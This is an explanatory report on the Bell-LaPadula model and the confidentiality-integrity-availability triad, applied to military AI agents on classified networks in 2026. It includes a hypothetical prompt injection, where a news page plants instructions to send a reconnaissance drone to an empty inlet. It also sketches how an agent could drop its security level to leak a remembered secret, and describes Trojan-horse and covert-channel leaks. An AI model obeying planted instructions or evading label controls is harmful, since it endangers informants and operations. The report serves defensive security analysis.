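# The Bell-LaPadula model and the confidentiality, integrity and availability triad as frameworks for securing military AI systems

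## Classified information, military AI and the three security goals

The Bell-LaPadula model is a set of formal rules that stop a computer system from passing classified information to people who lack the clearance for it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula began publishing it in 1973 at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation working for the US Air Force. The confidentiality, integrity and availability triad is the usual list of computer security goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it.

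The triad names three security goals without giving rules for reaching them, while Bell-LaPadula gives exact rules for only one of those goals, confidentiality. Neither was designed for machine learning, but armed forces now run language models on secret networks and let software steer vehicles. How well the frameworks fit these systems depends a good deal on their assumptions about documents, people and programs. Most of those assumptions come from the handling of classified paper.

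### Levels, compartments and clearances

Governments classify information because an enemy could use it, and they grade it because protection is expensive and some secrets matter more than others. The four US classification levels, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The scheme dates from an executive order President Roosevelt signed in March 1940, and President Truman later added Top Secret. A person gains access through a clearance, which the government grants after an investigation. Higher clearances require deeper investigations.

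Levels alone would let too many people see too much. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, a review for the Naval Research Laboratory, explained that officials therefore also put information on a sensitive subject into a named compartment, such as NUCLEAR. People who haven't been admitted to the compartment can't read the information, whatever their level. If a document belongs to several compartments, the reader must be admitted to all of them. The document's level and set of compartments together make up its label, written here in the form Secret/NUCLEAR.

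Two security labels can differ without either being higher than the other. For example, an officer with a Top Secret clearance and no compartments may not open a Confidential/NUCLEAR document. A technician cleared to Confidential/NUCLEAR may open that document, but may not open a Secret report that has no compartments.

A reader with sufficient clearance must also have a "need to know", meaning that whoever holds the document judges that the reader needs it for his or her job. Landwehr called the clearance check mandatory, because the law imposes it, and the need-to-know check discretionary, because it rests on the holder's judgement. Both terms carried over into computer security. Under mandatory access control, the system enforces the policy whatever its users want, while under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may read it.

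All of this assumes that the labels are right, and choosing them takes judgement. A document normally takes the level of its most sensitive part, but a collection can deserve a higher level than anything in it. Landwehr called this the aggregation problem. He imagined a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption about the location of a secret beam weapon, which could each be Unclassified alone but might be Top Secret together. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave an AI example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments could work out which units will struggle over the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment. Lee's example is hypothetical, but it would require only a routine question to an ordinary AI assistant.

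Many existing labels are also wrong, and a computer that enforces labels perfectly will enforce these mistakes too. An Air Force notice in August 2026 attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated procedures, and mentioned a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. That October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

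### When computers began to serve several levels at once

Early military computers were easy to protect because they worked on one batch of jobs at a time. Staff could guard the room, erase the memory between jobs and lock the tapes in a safe. These measures were no longer enough once time-sharing let many people, who might have different clearances, use the same machine at once from distant terminals. The alternative, a separate machine for each classification level, was miserable to work with. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force at the time, recalled that over a dozen times a day he would log off a Confidential system, cross a yard to another hut, show his pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system.

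The shared systems of the period did not inspire confidence. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalled how he and a few colleagues accidentally found ways around the protections of an early time-sharing machine, the Q-32. Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, described one of the more careful designs, a 1969 system that isolated its security mechanism so that people could examine it closely.

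In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, formed a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The task force produced the Defense Science Board report *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually known as the Ware report. The Defense Department marked it Confidential as a precaution, although, according to its title page, all the information in it was available in a good technical library.

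The task force mainly distinguished between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal on a protected line. The task force judged that existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. In an open environment, some users have no clearance and some terminals are unguarded. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure such a system, and it advised against putting classified information on one unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. It also asked the department to relax its directives, which then prohibited shared systems, because nobody could gain experience with these systems while they were prohibited.

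Two of the task force's technical observations still hold. The first is that an operating system is too large to test under every possible combination of conditions, and a programmer can leave a trap door in it, a hidden entry point that bypasses the controls. For the second, the task force ranked systems by what users can do on them, from running only fixed queries to writing any program they like, and held that security gets harder with each step. An AI agent that writes and runs code gives the highest of these capabilities to anyone who can type a request.

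A more specific worry was that programs read the files they open, and users seldom write the programs they run. Landwehr described a program that displays a document on a terminal and secretly makes a copy for its author. Security engineers call such a program a Trojan horse. Checking the user's clearance does not help, because the user is honest and properly cleared, and the program acts with the user's rights. The Pentagon's World Wide Military Command and Control System proved vulnerable to this attack, and the department responded by limiting the system to people with Top Secret clearance. This is a form of what the military calls system high, in which a whole network runs at one level and every user is cleared for everything on it. It works, but it requires clearing people for material they do not need and keeps everyone else off the network.

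The Air Force wanted something better, so it commissioned a study from James Anderson, a consultant who had sat on Ware's technical panel. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a secure system should do one or two things well, using mechanisms simple enough to verify and unlikely to change often. The study's lasting contribution is the reference monitor, a small component that checks every access against the policy and that no program can bypass.

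What this demands in practice is clearest in a set of working notes by three Air Force officers. Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, named three principles for the part of the system that they called the security kernel:

- complete mediation, meaning that the kernel stands between every program and every piece of sensitive data;
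- isolation, meaning that no other software can tamper with the kernel;
- simplicity, meaning that the kernel is small enough for people to show that it is correct.

The rest of the system no longer matters for security, because even an enemy who wrote all of it could get nothing past the kernel. The officers contrasted this with the common practice of hiring experts to break into a system and declaring it secure if they failed. Such a team finds the holes it thinks to look for, but an attacker needs only one that it missed. The same objection applies today to certifying a language model because testers could not make it misbehave.

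A reference monitor still needs a policy to enforce. The notes by Schell and colleagues list Bell and LaPadula's first report, which set out to supply that policy in mathematical form, among the projects their ideas had influenced. Schell and colleagues acknowledged that their own design did not try to control aggregation, inference from permitted data to forbidden data, or anything else that would require the kernel to understand how people would use the information. That was a sensible limit for files and simple programs. But language models are built to combine information and draw inferences from it, so much of the difficulty in securing them lies in the problems that design left out.

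### Where the triad came from and what it asks

The triad grew out of lists of threats, and each of its goals is to prevent one kind of threat. The Ware report described a deliberate attacker as someone who wants to obtain information from a system, to make it work to his advantage, or to make it unreliable or unusable for its owners. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer of MIT, who had served on Ware's technical panel, and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Landwehr used almost the same three categories in 1981.

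US federal law now defines information security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. For example, a report that identifies an informant must not reach the army he informs on. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. The statute includes authenticity under integrity, so that a reader can trust where the information came from. If someone falsifies a hospital's coordinates on a list of places that aircraft may not strike, integrity has failed, even if the list is never disclosed. Availability means timely and reliable access. An air-defence crew whose radar picture freezes during a raid has lost availability, even if no secrets have leaked and the stored tracks are accurate.

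The triad's goals can conflict, and it includes no method for choosing between them. For example, cutting the connection to an ally's network protects confidentiality but severely reduces availability. The triad also provides no rules for the smaller decisions that a computer must make thousands of times a second, such as whether a program may open a file. Bell-LaPadula provides such rules. In outline, a program may read only what its clearance covers, and an ordinary program may not pass what it reads to anything with a lower label. These rules do not protect integrity, since a program can read a forged map and act on it without breaking either one.

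### Military AI in late 2026

The most widely used military AI in the United States is an office assistant. The Department of Defense (still its formal name, though a 2025 executive order by President Trump renamed it the Department of War) opened the GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three run at Impact Level 5, the department's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users in July.

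Accounts differ on how much the platform can do by itself. The department said in May that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported an official's complaint that they could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox. Both accounts can be true if most of those "agents" are chat assistants with saved instructions. This report reserves the term AI agent for a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The Army has some agents of this kind that save labour. MeriTalk reported that one, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

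On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers Secret data. Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a "semi-official" term, generally refers to networks above Secret. At the time of the announcement, some of the companies had contracts and others had only agreements, a Pentagon official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Nvidia's deal concerns its Nemotron models, which developers use to build agents.

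Anthropic is missing from the list, although the military's classified systems had relied on its models. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department refused and designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026, and a second case was still before an appeals court in September. By then about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael called depending on one model a mistake because the military could fall behind the best models. The episode also shows that a contract dispute can threaten availability, since it can take away a model just as a cyberattack can.

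The arrangements are not settled. On 27 October, six months after the department announced the deals, Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study will examine whether one security approval could serve several organisations and how vendors should access customers' data across classified networks, a question central to confidentiality.

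Besides assistants, the armed forces use AI to support decisions and to run vehicles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's auditors, counted 378 reported AI uses across the department as of February. The best known is Maven, which finds and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to whatever looks abnormal. The news agency Report described several projects closer to the fighting in its account of GAO's findings, *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels. Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with their commanders. The Marine project would be hard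 to secure with any scheme that relies on asking a central authority for permission.

### An analyst, an agent and a drone

In a hypothetical case, an analyst holds a Secret clearance and has access to one compartment, NORTH, which covers reporting on a stretch of foreign coast. She uses an AI agent that reads Secret/NORTH reports and public web pages, writes summaries for a partner country's Unclassified network, and proposes tasks for a reconnaissance drone.

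Suppose she asks for a summary of ship movements. A Secret/NORTH report gives the exact minute a patrol boat left harbour, which only an informant on the quay could have known. A local news site mentions the same departure without the time. If the agent includes the minute in its summary, it may endanger the informant, even though the sentence doesn't look secret. Anyone can write a web page, so the news page may contain instructions planted to make the agent send the drone to an empty inlet. The drone may also lose its link to headquarters halfway through the search.

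This is close to what the Ware report calls an open environment, since people without clearance write some of what the agent reads and read some of what it writes. If the agent runs as an ordinary program at Secret/NORTH, Bell-LaPadula forbids it to write anything to the partner's network, including the summary or even a sentence copied from the news site.

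## The Bell-LaPadula rules

The ban on the agent's message depends only on labels, not on what the message contains. Bell-LaPadula treats a computer as a state machine, which is in one state at any moment and moves to another when a program makes a request. Bell and LaPadula defined which states count as secure. They wrote a rule for answering each kind of request and proved that a system that starts in a secure state and follows the rules stays in secure states.

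The model grew over about three years. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) dealt only with whether a reader has the clearance and the need to know. A second volume added the *-property (pronounced "star property"). The third volume (Bell, 1974) introduced the object hierarchy, the current level and trusted subjects. A 1976 report combined all this and applied it to Multics, a time-sharing operating system. The original mathematics is awkward to read because it comes from general systems theory, so *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) rewrote most of the 1976 version as an ordinary state machine.

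### The state and the access modes

People do not appear in the model directly. A subject, such as a running program, stands in for the user who started it, and it acts on objects, such as files. The state has four parts, written (b, M, f, H):

- b is the set of current accesses. Each member is a triple (s, o, x), meaning that subject s has object o open in mode x.
- M is the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry M[s, o] lists the modes in which s has permission to open o.
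- f is a set of three label functions. For a subject s, clearance(s) is the highest label it may read and current(s) is the label at which it is working now. For an object o, label(o) is the object's label.
- H is the object hierarchy, which records which objects sit directly inside which others, as files sit inside a directory.

M records what a subject has permission to open, and b records what it has open now. A request to open a file produces a decision and a resulting state. If the request is granted, the resulting state has one more triple in b; otherwise the state is unchanged.

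Bell and LaPadula built their access modes from two operations, observing an object (taking information out of it) and altering it (putting information in). Read access lets a subject only observe, append access lets it only alter, and write access lets it do both. Knowles (1985), in *A Discussion Of Formal Models*, called the name "write" an unfortunate choice. The name does cause confusion, because the slogan "no write down" also covers append access.

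Execute access allows neither observing nor altering, even though running a program usually reveals something about its contents. As Rushby pointed out, Bell and LaPadula said in a footnote that their abstract "execute" was not what computer hardware typically enforces. A designer who applies the model to a real machine should therefore treat permission to run a program as permission to read it.

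All of this assumes that the machine actually holds programs to the accesses in b. The original reports left this assumption unstated, and Rushby named it the Object Monitor Assumption. What a program outputs and stores may depend only on objects it has permission to observe, and it may change only objects it has permission to alter. For an AI agent, this means that everything the language model can draw on must count as an object with a label, including the conversation so far, notes saved from earlier sessions and documents that a search tool fetches. If the agent keeps notes that the system doesn't label, secrets can pass through them without appearing in b.

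### When one label dominates another

Every check in the model compares two labels. Label A dominates label B if A's classification level is at least as high as B's and A's compartments include all of B's. In symbols, (L₁, C₁) ≥ (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂, where L is a classification level and C is a set of compartments.

The analyst's label, Secret/NORTH, dominates Confidential/NORTH, because Secret is higher than Confidential and the compartments are the same. It also dominates plain Secret and plain Unclassified, because their levels are no higher than Secret and they have no compartments. Neither Secret/NORTH nor plain Top Secret dominates the other, because Secret is lower than Top Secret and plain Top Secret lacks the NORTH compartment.

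Two labels can share a compartment without either dominating the other. Knowles gave the example of Top Secret/NATO and Secret/NATO+NUCLEAR, where the plus sign joins two compartments. The first has the higher level, but the second has an extra compartment. A system that compares two such labels must refuse access.

Dominance is a partial order, which means it obeys three axioms. Every label dominates itself. If two labels dominate each other, they are the same label. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Knowles noted that the security proofs use only these axioms, so the proofs would still hold if an organisation replaced the military levels with another scheme of labels that obeys them.

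### The three security properties

A state is secure if every access in b satisfies three properties. The simple security property applies the rule for paper documents to computers. If a subject has an object open in a mode that allows observation, the subject's clearance must dominate the object's label.

The *-property limits an untrusted subject to reading objects at or below its current level, appending to objects at or above it, and using write access only at that level. The table gives the exact condition for each mode.

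| Access mode | Simple security property | *-property, for untrusted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Read | clearance(s) ≥ label(o) | current(s) ≥ label(o) |
| Append | no condition | label(o) ≥ current(s) |
| Write | clearance(s) ≥ label(o) | current(s) = label(o) |
| Execute | no condition | no condition |

The condition for write access follows from the conditions for read and append. Write access lets a subject both observe and alter an object, so the subject's current level and the object's label must dominate each other. By the second axiom, they must therefore be equal.

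The discretionary security property requires that, for every triple (s, o, x) in b, the permissions in M[s, o] include the mode x. This is the model's version of the discretionary need-to-know check. A subject must pass both this check and the label checks, so a file owner's permission cannot make up for a clearance that is too low.

The *-property ensures that whatever an untrusted program copies from one object to another ends up under a label at least as restrictive as the original. If the program is observing object P and altering object Q, then label(Q) ≥ current(s) and current(s) ≥ label(P), so by the third axiom label(Q) ≥ label(P). Because a subject's clearance always dominates its current level, an untrusted subject that satisfies the *-property also satisfies the simple security property, a consequence Knowles complained the 1976 report should have mentioned. The simple security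 property therefore makes a difference only for trusted subjects.

As a side effect of the append condition, an Unclassified program may add material to a Secret log that it cannot read. This leaks no secrets, but the program could fill the log with false entries. Bell-LaPadula has no rule against that, though later integrity models do.

### Why "no read up" is not enough

The simple security property stops anyone from opening a document above their clearance, but it does not protect against Trojan horses. Suppose the analyst opens the Secret/NORTH report in a document viewer written by a programmer who works for a foreign government and has no clearance.

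The viewer opens the report for reading, which the simple security property allows because the viewer runs with the analyst's clearance. It then opens an Unclassified file for appending. The simple security property does not restrict append access, and the programmer, who owns the file, has already given the analyst permission to append to it. The viewer copies the report into this file, and the programmer later reads it there. Every access satisfies both the simple security property and the discretionary security property.

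Under the *-property, while the viewer has either file open, the system will refuse to open the other. To read the report, the viewer needs a current level that dominates Secret/NORTH. To append to the programmer's file, it needs a current level that Unclassified dominates, which can only be Unclassified itself.

Bell and LaPadula had noticed the gap by the end of their first report. They described a subject that appends highly classified information to a file with a lower label, so that another subject with a low clearance can read it, and they concluded that the system must prevent this. Bell later explained in more detail that a subject that can observe a high object and alter a low one might move information from the high object to the low one. The low object's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system could no longer control who sees them. So the system must not allow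 that combination of accesses.

Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, explained that an operating system can check a program when it asks to open a file, but cannot follow what the program does with the data inside its own memory. The rule is strict because the system therefore has to assume that a program may copy anything it can observe into anything it can alter. According to the 1976 report, which Rushby quoted, the model aims at "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself".

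Offices that use paper have no equivalent of the *-property. A cleared officer could copy a secret onto an unmarked sheet, and the government relies on the clearance investigation to find people who won't. The document viewer has had no such investigation. The drawback of the *-property is that it restricts trustworthy programs as much as malicious ones.

### Current level and trusted subjects

A subject's clearance is the highest level at which it may work, and its current level is the one at which it is working now. Despite the name, a current level is a full label, including compartments. The *-property uses the current level because, if it used the clearance, an analyst cleared to Secret could never write an Unclassified email on a shared system. Instead, she can log in at Unclassified, write the email, and log in again at Secret/NORTH to read her reports. While she works at Unclassified,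 she cannot read anything secret, even though her clearance would allow it.

The current level began as a way to simplify the checks. The original *-property required every object a subject could alter to dominate every object it could observe, so before granting a new access, the system had to compare the new object with everything the subject already had open. Bell noticed that all the objects a subject has open in write mode must share one label. Objects open for reading lie at or below that label, and objects open for appending lie at or above it. If the system records this label as the subject's current level, it can check a new access with a single comparison.

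The newer version is slightly stricter. Under the pairwise rule, a program with nothing open could open one Secret file for reading and another for appending, since neither access could move information downward. If the system has recorded the program's current level as Unclassified, the newer rule blocks the read until the program changes level. Bell thought the newer version lost little generality.

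A subject must request a change to its current level. The system grants the request if the subject's clearance dominates the new level and, for an untrusted subject, if everything it has open would still satisfy the *-property at that level. An untrusted program that has the informant's report open therefore cannot drop to Unclassified. It can move up if it has nothing open for writing or appending at the lower level. To combine a Secret/NORTH report with a Confidential/SOUTH one, a program needs a user cleared for both compartments and a current level of at least Secret/NORTH+SOUTH. Whatever it writes will then carry at least that label, so an agent that reads from many compartments will produce documents that few people are cleared to open.

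The object hierarchy, H, causes more trouble than its small part in the proofs suggests. Bell added it to match Multics, where a directory holds the access permissions for the files inside it, so anyone who can write to the directory can grant or withdraw those permissions. H must be a tree or a set of trees, with no loops and no object directly inside two others. Bell also recommended that an object's label always dominate the label of its directory, a condition he called compatibility. Some directories need high labels because file names can themselves be secret. A program reaches a file through the directories above it, so Unclassified users couldn't reach an Unclassified file inside a Secret directory anyway.

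Knowles applied these rules to a user who creates a file and then edits it. To create the file, the user must be able to alter the directory, so the directory's label must dominate the user's current level. The compatibility requirement means that the new file's label must dominate the directory's. To edit the file, the user needs write access, so the user's current level must equal the file's label. The user's level and both labels must therefore be the same, unless the user changes level between creating and editing the file. Knowles concluded that editing would be painless only in parts of the system that have a single label, and asked what had happened to multilevel security.

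Some jobs require moving information downward. A program that prepares a cleaned-up version of a Secret report for Unclassified readers must observe the original and alter something at a lower level, which the *-property forbids. Bell's answer was to exempt certain subjects, called trusted subjects, from the *-property. A trusted subject must still obey the discretionary property and the simple security property, so it cannot read above its clearance. Bell insisted that a subject be exempted only if someone shows that it will not mix information in the way the *-property is meant to prevent.

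That standard is hard to meet even for a small program that a reviewer can read line by line. Nobody can yet meet it for a language model that takes in text from strangers, so the analyst's agent has to count as an untrusted subject, however well it has behaved so far.

### The Basic Security Theorem

A system is secure if it can never reach an insecure state. The Basic Security Theorem makes it possible to establish this by checking one step at a time. In the form that applies to the full model, it says that a system is secure if and only if its initial state is secure and every action it can take meets two conditions:

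1. The action adds no access to b that would violate any of the three properties in the new state.
2. The action removes from b any existing access that would violate one of them in the new state.

The second condition matters because labels and permissions can change while a file is open. A colleague may be reading a file when its owner withdraws their permission to read it, so the rule for withdrawing permission deletes both the entry from M and the matching access from b.

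The proof is by induction on the sequence of states z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. The initial state z₀ is secure by assumption. Suppose some state in the sequence is secure, and consider any access in b in the next state. If the latest action added it, the access satisfies the three properties by condition 1. If the access was already there, it still satisfies them, because condition 2 requires the action to remove any access it makes illegal. The next state is therefore secure, and by induction so is every state in the sequence. Conversely, an action that adds or keeps an illegal access leads to an insecure state, so a secure system cannot contain such an action.

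Bell and LaPadula's simpler first version, from 1973, assumed that clearances and labels never change, so existing accesses could not become illegal and only new ones needed checking. They then extended it to systems that may raise a subject's clearance or lower an object's label. Neither change can break the simple security property, because a clearance that dominated a label before the change still dominates it afterwards.

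Designers use the theorem by writing a fixed set of rules for handling requests and showing that each rule preserves security. The 1976 report gave eleven rules, modelled on Multics. For example, when a subject asks to read an object, the system checks that M gives permission, that the subject's clearance dominates the object's label and, if the subject is untrusted, that its current level also dominates it. If all the checks succeed, the system adds the triple to b. The rule for giving up an access needs no checks, since removing a triple from b cannot make a secure state insecure.

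In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean proved that the Basic Security Theorem also holds for a model that lets programs copy secrets into unclassified files, so the theorem cannot show that Bell and LaPadula chose the right definition of security. They had not said that it could, and they warned in their first report that the result applies only if the system guarantees that nothing can get around the rules. Anderson's reference monitor is meant to provide that guarantee.

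Researchers have since checked the proofs by machine. Knowles translated the 1976 model into VERUS, a language for writing specifications and proofs, and proved that each rule preserves security. A person still had to guide the software, but only one or two of the proofs were difficult. Knowles also found that the report had left some functions undefined, including the one that decides who may change permissions on the topmost directory.

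Cristiá and Rossi completely automated the process for the 1973 version with the *-property, using {log}, a solver for formulas about sets. For each rule, they had the solver search for a case in which a property holds before the rule runs and fails afterwards. If the solver finds that no such case exists, this proves that the rule preserves the property. Their model needed 60 such proofs, some of them for basic consistency conditions, and a laptop finished them all in 11.5 seconds. Proving that the rules for read and write access preserve the *-property took about half of that time.

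Their version also runs as a program, so they could test requests. In one test, a subject opened a low object for writing and then asked to read a higher one that its clearance covered. The program denied the request because the subject could have copied from the higher object into the lower. They also found that the rule for granting permissions doesn't cover the case where the recipient already has the permission. The gap is harmless, but they found it more than 45 years after the model appeared.

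### Five requests from the analyst's agent

Suppose the agent runs as an untrusted subject whose clearance and current level are both Secret/NORTH, and M permits every access it requests. Then only the labels can block its requests.

| Request | Object's label | Rule applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the informant's report | Secret/NORTH | Simple security and *-property: the agent's label equals the report's, so it dominates | Granted |
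| Read a report on the next stretch of coast | Secret/SOUTH | Simple security: the agent's clearance lacks SOUTH | Refused |
| Read a saved copy of the news page | Unclassified | Simple security and *-property: Secret/NORTH dominates Unclassified | Granted |
| Append a summary to a file on the partner's network | Unclassified | *-property: Unclassified does not dominate Secret/NORTH | Refused |
| Open the drone's task list to read and change it | Secret/NORTH | Simple security and *-property: the agent's current level equals the list's label | Granted |

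The news page has to be a copy that someone has already brought onto the classified network. To fetch the live page, the agent would have to send a request to an Unclassified web server. The request would write information to an object below the agent's current level, and the requested address could easily reveal what the analyst is interested in.

The system grants the request to change the drone's task list regardless of the agent's reasons. If the agent follows instructions planted in the news page to search an empty inlet, it breaks no Bell-LaPadula rule, because the model always permits information to flow upward, here from an Unclassified page to a Secret/NORTH list.

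The agent could try to get around the refusal to write to the partner's network by closing the informant's report and the task list, asking to lower its current level to Unclassified, and then writing the summary. The rule for changing level allows this because nothing above Unclassified is still open. But the agent's memory still contains the time, to the minute, that the patrol boat left harbour. Knowles saw the same problem in ordinary programs, which can read a file into memory, change level and write the contents to a file at the lower level. He proposed that the system either label each program's memory as well as its files, or fix a user's level for a whole session, so that changing it requires logging out and back in. For an agent, logging out would have to mean discarding the whole conversation and any saved notes, and starting again at Unclassified with a language model that has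 never seen the report.

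## Why a system can obey the rules and still leak

Wiping the agent's memory whenever it changes level would not be enough, because a program can also store a secret in the list of files it has open. Rushby described this trick, which P. S. Tasker of MITRE had discovered. Suppose a Trojan horse has read the byte 10110010 in a Secret/NORTH report. It picks eight Unclassified files and opens the first, third, fourth and seventh for reading, which the rules allow because it is reading downward. It then closes the report and requests that its current level be lowered to Unclassified. The system allows this because every file the program still has open is Unclassified. The program then checks which of the eight files it has open, recovers the byte and writes it to an Unclassified file.

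Every state along the way is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition. The definition covers what a program has open at each moment, but not the choice of what to open, which is how the secret leaked.

### A theorem about induction

The Basic Security Theorem does not rule out such leaks, because its proof would work for almost any definition of a secure state. McLean showed this in 1985 by proving the theorem for a reversed version of the *-property, which Marvin Schaefer had suggested to him as a challenge. Under this †-property ("dagger property"), a subject may have an object open for writing only if current(s) ≥ label(o). A program working at Secret may therefore write to any Unclassified file, such as the *Washington Post* in McLean's example.

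He then called a state "secure" if it satisfied the simple security property, the †-property and the discretionary security property. The same proof by induction works with the †-property in place of the *-property.

Rushby observed that the same argument works for any property one can check by inspecting a single state, such as "no program has more than ten files open". McLean concluded that the theorem is "a property of state indexing, not of security". It holds because states follow one another in a numbered sequence, whatever "secure" means.

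Bell and LaPadula had claimed little more than that. They wanted to show that a system can maintain security one step at a time, and they contrasted this with avoiding deadlock, where programs wait for each other forever, though McLean thought a similar theorem would hold for deadlock. He mainly criticized other people, who cited the theorem as a reason to prefer the model and expected every new model to come with its own theorem. He thought this distracted them from asking whether the definition captures what people mean by security, and whether a real system meets it. The machine-checked proofs by Knowles and by Cristiá and Rossi show that particular rules meet the definition, which helps with part of the second question but not with the first.

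### System Z

The reversed rule is obviously bad, so a defender could reply that Bell and LaPadula simply chose the right one. In *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), McLean therefore kept their definition and built an absurd system, System Z, that satisfies it. System Z has only one type of action. When any subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest possible label, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the access.

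If the programmer with no clearance asks for the informant's report, System Z relabels the report, the programmer and everything else on the machine as Unclassified. The new access satisfies the simple security property because Unclassified dominates itself, and it satisfies the *-property in every mode because all the labels are now equal. It also satisfies the discretionary property because System Z has just granted the permission. Existing accesses remain legal for the same reasons. System Z therefore starts in a secure state and remains in one, even though anyone can read anything.

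The 1976 report's rule for relabelling would have prevented this, since it forbids an untrusted subject to lower an object's label. But Bell and LaPadula left that condition out of their definition of security, and Rushby noticed that the proof of security does not need it, although he considered it "utterly essential" to any real security.

McLean tried to repair the definition by forbidding any single action from both granting a new access and changing a label. System Z fails because it does both at once. He admitted that the repair was incomplete, because a system could still lower a file's label while nobody had the file open and then let an uncleared user open it, and each action would pass. He came to doubt that one definition of security could suit every system, and suggested working out what security means for each application separately.

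### What the model was for

McLean first presented System Z in June 1986 on an Arpanet mailing list, where the replies took three main forms. Some people asked who cared. Others held that the model implicitly includes the tranquility principle, under which labels do not change while the system runs. A third group argued that the eleven Multics rules are part of the model and that they exclude System Z.

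McLean answered each of these in the 1987 paper. The 1976 report does not mention tranquility, and its eleventh rule violates it by letting subjects change the labels of objects. The report presents the Multics rules as one specific solution. McLean compared them to the point (3, 4), which is a correct example of a point five units from the origin but does not show that the coordinates of every such point add up to seven. To those who did not care, he pointed out that the Defense Department, in its 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers, came close to requiring a model of this type and treated the *-property as sufficient protection against Trojan horses.

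Bell gave the fullest defence a year later in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988). He compared his model to Newton's theory of gravity, which leaves out most of the world to explain part of it. The model covers three aspects of security and was never meant to cover the rest. Engineers who use it must first describe the real system faithfully and then decide whether they want each transition. If the description includes System Z's transition, they can ask the designer whether it is intentional.

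Bell argued that regrading every file in a system might be acceptable. Forward observers, who direct artillery from near the enemy, may carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if they are about to be captured. The computer overwrites every file and then regrades the empty files to Unclassified. Bell wrote that many accredited systems already had such a function, so a definition of security that prohibited regrading everything would rule out something the military wanted.

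He also distinguished strong tranquility, in which the labels of objects never change after the initial state, from weak tranquility, in which they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. The observers' computer satisfies the weak version but not the strong one. System Z violates the strong version, and it also violates the weak one unless every user has authority to regrade the whole machine. Bell said that his first volume, from 1973, included the strong version. That is compatible with McLean's complaint, which concerned the 1976 report.

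Bell was right that the model can describe System Z without recommending it. But his example also supports McLean, because the overwriting protects the observers' secrets, and Bell acknowledged that the model doesn't show the overwriting. A machine that wipes its files before regrading them looks the same in the model as one that doesn't. A buyer who knows only that a system satisfies Bell-LaPadula therefore doesn't know whether it wipes its files first.

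Those securing a military system should check who can change labels, and when. This matters more now that the Pentagon is testing AI tools to help classify and declassify documents. If someone tricks such a tool into recommending a lower label and the system applies it, every later access to the document can be allowed under the model's rules.

A program that is trusted for good reason can also leak information if a file's label changes while the program is using it. In an example Rushby took from T. Taylor, a trusted subject is copying one Confidential file into another when a second subject raises the source file to Secret and adds Secret material to it. The trusted subject then copies that material into the Confidential file, because its designers had not considered that labels might change while it ran. The system can prevent this by refusing to relabel any object that a subject has open.

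### Noninterference

Strong tranquility would have stopped System Z, but not the trick with the eight files, because no object's label changes in that trick. Catching it requires a definition of security based on what people can find out. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* explains that Bell-LaPadula describes mechanisms that prevent illegal flows of information but doesn't define what it means for there to be no illegal flow.

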